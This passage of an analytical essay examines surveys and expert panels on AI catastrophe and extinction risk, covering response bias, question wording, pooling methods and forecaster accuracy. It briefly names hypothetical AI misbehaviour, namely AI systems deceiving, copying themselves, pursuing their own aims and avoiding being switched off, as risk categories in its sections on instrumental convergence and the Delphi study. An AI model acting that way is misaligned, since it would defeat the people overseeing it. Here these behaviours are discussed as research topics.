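The anomaly also complicates an argument in AI Impacts' FAQ that the groups' answers can be combined because the groups were random samples of the same population. By this reasoning, if the typical researcher sees a 5% risk within 100 years, they must see at least a 5% risk over all time. But if the typical researcher sees a 10% risk from loss of control, they must also see at least a 10% risk in general, and the median answer to the general question was 5%. The surveys show that the typical researcher did not consider the danger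 negligible, but not whether they put the risk at 5% or 10%.

### What the surveys leave out about survivable disasters

In 2022 respondents gave "on balance bad" outcomes an average probability of 17%, slightly more than the 14% for "extremely bad" ones. The category has no death toll or monetary value attached, so we can't treat it as a measure of disasters that humanity survives. It would add almost nothing to expected deaths if everyone who used it was thinking of lasting unemployment, but 170 million if they were all thinking of disasters that kill a billion people.

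The question is also about AI's *overall* effect in the long run. Someone who expects AI to help start a war that kills 500 million people, and then to cure most diseases for centuries afterwards, could reasonably answer "on balance good" or even "extremely good". Any of the five categories may therefore include survivable disasters, so the probability of such disasters cannot be calculated by subtraction.

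AI Impacts did ask about smaller dangers in another part of the 2023 survey. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. About 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 73% did so for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario might deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The answers therefore don't provide the separate figures for probability and size needed to calculate expected harm.

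In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of the 327 participants agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The comparison with nuclear war sets a rough minimum size for the harm, but participants who called it plausible could have meant a probability of 1% or 50%. Because the question had no upper limit on harm, it also covered extinction.

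### Who answered

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed a survey to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern.

AI Impacts replies that large surveys usually have low response rates. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) had more than 4,000 respondents, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at only 4%. These comparisons are a fair defence of AI Impacts' effort, though a survey with a typical response rate can still have a biased sample.

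The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, so most people would not have known that the survey covered extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People already committed to AI safety therefore cannot account for the median, though they could have raised the mean.

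Some groups were less likely to respond than others, which affects the results in different directions. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher than other respondents'.

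Sceptics might also have given up when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished, and AI Impacts shows that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who left or skipped the questions had been among the least concerned. The 2022 results are less certain, because only 73% of respondents finished. If everyone who left had been among the least concerned, the true median for a question at the end of that survey would be the answer now at about the 31st percentile. There is no sign that those who left were all unconcerned, but the 2022 results could still have a sizeable bias.

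### Objections to the questions themselves

Several researchers told Scientific American that the survey encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept. His objection is a good reason not to quote the "extremely bad" figure as a plain forecast, but it does not apply to the three questions on extinction or disempowerment, which make no such assumption and received higher average answers.

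Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without explaining how extinction would happen or what the AI systems involved could do. More detail would have made the numbers easier to interpret, because respondents would have been judging the same event. It would not necessarily have lowered them, since respondents gave higher numbers on the control question, which included a broad cause.

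Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, making the sample more junior. Grace and colleagues found, however, that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. They have no comparable check for ethics researchers, so the results describe people who publish at technical venues.

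Other critics noted that AI Impacts receives money from funders linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts replied that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. Funders' interests may well help explain why the survey includes questions about extinction. They explain the answers less convincingly, particularly as half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

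Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and Grace largely accepts this. The FAQ calls the numbers rough estimates and defends them mainly as evidence against the old assumption that nobody who works on AI worries about it.

In a separate experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Both points make it unlikely that the typical researcher meant a tiny probability, but they do not show that 5% is accurate.

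### Familiarity with the arguments

Many AI researchers may have answered these questions without knowing the main arguments about AI risk. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to the argument that AI might take control from people permanently.

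The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to seek them out. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and 111 people is a small sample. But if AI Impacts' respondents were similar, many of them estimated the probability of permanent disempowerment without knowing the main account of how it would happen. They may have been thinking mostly of extinction, or of dangers they knew better, such as war and dictatorship.

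## What do the 2026 expert panels expect below the level of extinction?

The surveys of AI researchers provide little information about how large a survivable disaster might be, but two studies from 2026 attach sizes to such disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people and about one that kills more than 10% of humanity. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do within five years.

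### At least 50 deaths or $100 billion

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel sends forecasting questions to the same people every month for three years to track how their opinions change. Its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was mainly about catastrophe.

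Respondents estimated the chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts here, whereas in the 2022 tournament their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about a sixth of the experts'. Although the two studies had different participants and dates, the contrast suggests that superforecasters' low forecasts for extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless. They seem to expect serious accidents and attacks but doubt that these would grow into something much larger.

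Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% probability of the event gives roughly a 16% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035.

The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these could meet the threshold without coming anywhere near a global catastrophe.

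### Slow and rapid progress

The panel considered the larger disaster, a global catastrophe caused by AI, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' median forecasts with no scenario assumed.

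| Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The difference may be partly because the scenarios stop at 2030. AI could progress slowly until then and very quickly afterwards, so the slow-progress estimate of 2% for 2100 does not assume that AI remains an assistant all century.

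In 2025, the experts had given some indication of how plausible they found each scenario. On average, they predicted that 23% of panel members would say the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves about half for something in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented these figures as the scenarios' probabilities. The institute changed the wording after readers pointed out that predicting colleagues' answers is different from predicting the world.

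In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and push governments to require protections before one that large occurred.

How quickly governments would act is uncertain. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the terms of the forecast question because the models had already been released. It does show that a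 government can restrict particular models very quickly, but this export control is much narrower than the protections these forecasters had in mind.

### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI?

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, such as a natural pandemic or a nuclear war. Without assuming any scenario, the median expert put the chance at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%.

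The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each expert's expected risk by dividing their probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

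Subtracting the median AI risk from the median total risk gives a rough estimate of the risk from other causes. By 2100 it is about 5 percentage points in the rapid scenario (15% minus 10%) and also about 5 with no scenario assumed (10% minus 5%). In the slow scenario, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and the remainder is again about 5 points. Subtracting medians can mislead, but the pattern suggests that most of these experts saw AI as adding to existing dangers. If they had expected powerful AI to prevent pandemics and wars on a large scale, the remainder should have been smaller in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

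The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, which search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale. On 10 September 2026 their median forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two and a half to three times the human experts'. For 2050 the models ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The models may have read the human panel's results before answering, so their forecasts are not independent evidence that the experts' numbers are too low.

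### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their expert panel in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

The 24 risks come from a catalogue that groups dangers described in 74 earlier frameworks. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

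| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
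| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Experts estimated probabilities under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The next table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks, with 95% intervals where Saeri and colleagues give them in their main results.

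| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Misalignment" covers AI systems acting against human goals or values. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

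The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. They expected mitigation to cut the chance by a little under half for dangerous capabilities and by more than half for competitive dynamics, but no risk fell below 5%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%.

These reductions are a loose guide to what policy could achieve. The experts were not estimating the effect of a specific law or safety technique. The organisers kept the description of mitigation short to avoid steering people towards a particular figure, and experts may have pictured very different measures. The larger risks could also fall further because they started higher.

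The choice of raters probably pushed the numbers up. People rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and someone who specialises in a danger may well worry about it more than most. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some raters had also volunteered through a public form. But the ranking does not depend entirely on specialists. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%.

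### A million deaths or $100 billion

Very different losses count as equivalent at the top level of the scale. If a million deaths and $100 billion mark the same level of harm, each death is equivalent to $100,000. By the same calculation, a death is equivalent to $2 billion under the Wave 9 threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, and to $2.2 million under one threshold in the automated forecasts, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion.

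The ratio of dollars to deaths in each threshold shows which part is easier to reach, though none of these studies set out to put a price on life. At $2.2 million per death, the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, less than a twentieth of its threshold for deaths. Much of the 21% may therefore refer to economic damage.

The instructions make this more likely. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that ran the study, says experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A cyberattack with 20 deaths and $150 billion in losses would count as "catastrophic" because of its financial losses, even though its death toll is only "substantial".

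The question also covered the harm from each risk over five years, whereas Wave 9 covered a single event, so many small losses could add up to a catastrophe. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after noticing in testing that some risks already do more damage than that every year.

Cybercrime losses can easily add up to more than even the higher figure without any single crime coming close to Wave 9's threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert in Wave 9 expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the slow forecast adds up to more than $100 billion between 2026 and 2030. AI would cause only part of these losses, but that part could be large, since many respondents named AI-enabled deception as a main driver.

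Wave 9 implies about a 16% chance by 2031 of *any* AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Differences in method help explain the higher figure. The Delphi scale also included losses with no price or death toll, such as a total surveillance state, and the experts' figures are means, which a worried minority can pull upwards.

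In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over five years, these rates give about 1.5% and 7%. Epidemics that kill a million people must be even less likely. If those estimates are roughly right, epidemics can explain only a minor part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and the rest must come from war, other weapons or damage that kills few people.

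The 21% therefore cannot be converted into expected deaths. Multiplying it by a million gives 210,000, which is too high if most of the probability refers to financial losses. It could be far too low if some of the probability refers to disasters that kill hundreds of millions, since the top level has no upper limit and explicitly includes threats to humanity's existence.

### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

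The figures for all 24 risks cannot be added to get the chance of some AI catastrophe by 2030, because the total would exceed 100%. Eighteen of the figures are at least 10% and the other six are at least 5%. With the exact figures for the five risks that experts rated most severe, which include false information at 12.8%, the total is at least 250%.

Adding up the probabilities for the 24 risks gives the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level. But one disaster can count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a race between companies led to the system's hasty release, it could also count under competitive dynamics.

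The experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would become catastrophic. If the risks were independent, it would be above 90%. If the other risks became catastrophic only when dangerous capabilities did too, it would be 21.5%. The experts' answers are compatible with anything between these two figures, but the risks are not independent, because the same technical advances and the same failures of regulation would make many of them worse together.

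### Between one million and 800 million deaths

Neither study gives the probability that AI will cause a disaster that kills, say, 10 million or 100 million people. The Delphi scale does not distinguish between death tolls above one million. In Wave 9, the next threshold after 50 deaths was 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War, about 3%, would kill roughly 250 million people today, which is above the Delphi limit and between the two Wave 9 thresholds.

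Disasters of this size could matter a great deal for expected harm. In Wave 9 the medians for 2050 were 62% for the smaller event and 2% for the global catastrophe, so about 60 percentage points belong to events in between. The panel's answers fit two very different cases equally well. If all of these events killed 100 people each, they would contribute 60 expected deaths. If 10 of the 60 points were for pandemics or wars that killed 100 million people, those alone would contribute 10 million. The global catastrophes contribute at least 16 million (2% of 800 million).

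The automated forecasts include intermediate levels of severity, but economic damage or illness can also meet those thresholds, so the forecasts don't count deaths alone. They also cover the cumulative harm from many incidents. The biosecurity study counts only deaths, but it is limited to epidemics, and its threshold of 100,000 deaths is below the gap between one million and 800 million. Calculating expected deaths from the two panels therefore requires an assumption about how quickly the probability falls across that gap.

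## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. But the 2022 forecasters also answered many shorter-term questions, and some of those answers can now be checked.

### The first 38 outcomes

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions and found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

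Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
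| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than took place. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate.

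Educated members of the public did much worse than either group. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which limits what we can learn from the scores about extinction. A forecaster who always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero, and would get a perfect score on that question every year unless extinction occurred.

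The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risk by 2100, but all the correlations were close to zero. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. Karger had warned Rodriguez that this might happen, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who disagreed strongly about the risks had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so scoring those forecasts reveals little about whose view of the risks is more accurate, and exponential growth looks much like no growth at first.

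The conditional forecasts of people who underestimated AI progress suggest that correcting this error would raise their estimates of the danger only modestly. Assuming AGI by 2070, or rapid rather than slow progress, raised their median risk estimates for 2100 fivefold at most. A fivefold increase matters, but it would still leave the superforecasters' estimates below those of the people who put the risk at 20%.

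Superforecasting was not invented to measure remote dangers, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022). They were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had criticised the method for presuming to do so. They wrote that its purpose was to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, which required questions whose answers would soon be known.

The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030 and may show a clearer difference in accuracy between the groups. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

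### Putting a number on a remote danger

Karger told 80,000 Hours that most research on forecasting concerns questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. People's estimates become much harder to interpret far below that range.

Rounding is one reason these probabilities may be inaccurate. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) points out that people asked for a probability tend to answer in multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points. Someone who does this and thinks the chance of extinction is 1% has to answer 0% or 5%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance implies 80 million expected deaths, but an answer of 0% implies none and an answer of 5% implies 400 million.

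People are also poor at adjusting a probability to the size of the event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn of forecasters who think a war in the next three years is less likely than a war in one of those years, or that a war anywhere is less likely than a war in one particular region. Both judgments are logically impossible. A forecaster who makes the same mistake about harm might give a 5% chance both to a disaster that kills a million people and to one that kills everyone. The second would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so a probability chosen with little thought about scale would put nearly all the expected harm in extinction.

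Asking people about an unlikely event can change the answers they give. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise give it too little weight or ignore it.

The most striking evidence comes from the institute's experiment with members of the public, mentioned earlier. They first answered in percentages, and their medians for 2100 were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. When the same people then saw a list of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes, which are 600,000 and 750,000 times lower.

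The second set of answers is not obviously better than the first. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people picked the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant "about as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a particular number.

The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed over which had mattered more. One thought that "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries, while percentages make them think of elections. Another expected the list of rare events to account for most of the effect. The form of a number can matter by itself. In experiments that Denes-Raj studied, people judged an event less likely when its probability appeared as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200, though both equal 5%. Haase, Renkewitz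 and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, note that research on risk has no standard way of measuring what people believe.

Comparison with a known risk can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then raised his estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, and Karger did not yet know whether such comparisons help on average. An early experiment with a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers.

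An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought specialists were less easily swayed than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

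These effects are unlikely to distort both probabilities equally, which is the main danger when dividing up expected harm. Suppose a forecaster would on reflection give 5% to a global catastrophe and 0.05% to extinction, but writes 5% and 1% because very small percentages feel unnatural. This raises the extinction figure from a hundredth of the catastrophe figure to a fifth. A list of very rare events could cause the opposite error, making the extinction figure too low. In either case the probability of extinction is the less reliable of the two, and an error in it also distorts the share of expected harm attributed to irreversible losses.

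### Pooling a panel that disagrees

Excluding the seven participants who answered exactly zero, the tournament's forecasts for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. Any single number based on these forecasts depends heavily on how one combines them.

The mean and the median are the familiar ways to combine forecasts. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. Under this method, the gap between one in a million and one in a thousand counts about as much as the gap between one in a thousand and 50%.

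The five members of a hypothetical panel put the chance of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. All five also give a 10% chance to a disaster that kills one billion people but that humanity survives. That disaster contributes 100 million expected deaths under every method of combining their estimates. Extinction would kill eight billion people.

| Method | Pooled chance of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Extinction's share of all expected deaths |
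|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.37% | 30 million | 23% |
| Median | 1% | 80 million | 44% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 818 million | 89% |

The same five opinions can thus make extinction either a minor part of expected deaths or nearly all of them, depending on how they are combined. The methods also differ in whose opinion affects the result most. If the most worried member moves from 40% to 80%, the mean rises to 18.2% and the geometric mean only to 0.53%. If the least worried member moves from one in a million to one in a billion, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls to 0.09%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so anyone using it must first decide how to handle zeros. The median stays the same in all of these cases.

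The right method depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out the correct rule for a range of situations in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Averaging is correct if the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. The geometric mean is correct if, for example, the forecasters are all repeating the same evidence. If they began with the same prior probability and then each found separate evidence, the correct rule is to multiply their odds and adjust for the shared prior.

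That last rule can give surprising results. Suppose two forecasters both say 1%. If both started from 0.1%, each has found evidence that raised the odds about tenfold, and the two pieces together imply a probability of about 9%. If both started from 50%, each has found strong evidence against the event, and the combined probability is about 0.01%. The forecasters say 1% in both cases, so a formula that uses only their stated numbers cannot produce both results.

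Because each forecaster usually has only part of the available information, tournament organisers often push a pooled probability further from 50%, a step called extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small push is more likely to improve one common type of average than to worsen it. For the invented panel, doubling the average of the log-odds would turn 0.37% into 0.0014%. Such an adjustment would be hard to defend for AI, because the forecasters have mostly read the same arguments and extremizing would count them several times.

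Judging by the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants, much of the disagreement about AI seems to be over which general picture of the world is right. This most resembles a case where only one of several alternatives applies, which favours combining forecasts by taking their mean. But the mean depends on who is in the panel. If every concerned member gave 20% and every sceptic 0.12%, the medians for their groups, a panel with equal numbers from each side would average about 10%, and one with nine sceptics for every concerned member about 2%.

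### Who takes part

The tournament's participants were not a representative sample of either experts or superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that experts willing to debate human extinction with strangers for months are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so would be more likely to accept arguments for high risk. This is a guess, because nobody tested the participants' personalities.

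According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This suggests that estimates differ partly because some people find the world more dangerous than others do. But the correlation need not be a bias, since the three dangers share some causes, such as weak governments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think selection bias mostly raises the estimates. Some people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can transform the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting and effective altruism communities also overlap, and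 people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

Selection can also make estimates too low. Superforecasters earn that title on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change is usually wise. That habit would lower their estimates of an unprecedented event whether or not it was likely, and it fits their larger errors on AI benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation but find them less persuasive. They also set these reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who uses a high estimate to justify restricting people's freedom.

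### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection than selection. They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record, but that all three are inadequate for forecasting extinction from AI.

An insurer can estimate one driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed the extinction of other animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It is also hard to extrapolate from the deaths AI has caused so far. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that these deaths are too few to establish a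 trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments respond. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Even if those estimates were sound, they would not show whether people could control AGI.

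That leaves judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record could ever show whose judgement to trust. If one forecaster says 1%, another says one in a million, and the event does not happen, standard scoring rules give them almost the same score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the Brier rule, which penalises them less, each would need about a trillion.

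Those figures assume that the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects both alike, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. That is far fewer, but the tournament has produced only 38 outcomes so far.

They accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings, but it cannot supply evidence that no participant has. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so participants in a later exercise could do well by predicting that others will stay close to those numbers. The resulting agreement would look like knowledge. Shendruk (2026) makes a related argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, that pooling only turns many baseless numbers into one. Pooling clearly did help on the 38 resolved questions, but it works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person, so it can't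 remove an error that everyone shares.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments using forecasts of human extinction from AI to justify policy. They think a government that limits what people may do, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, owes those people an explanation, and that an estimate of 3% from some forecasters is a weak one. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and think forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects could be useful.

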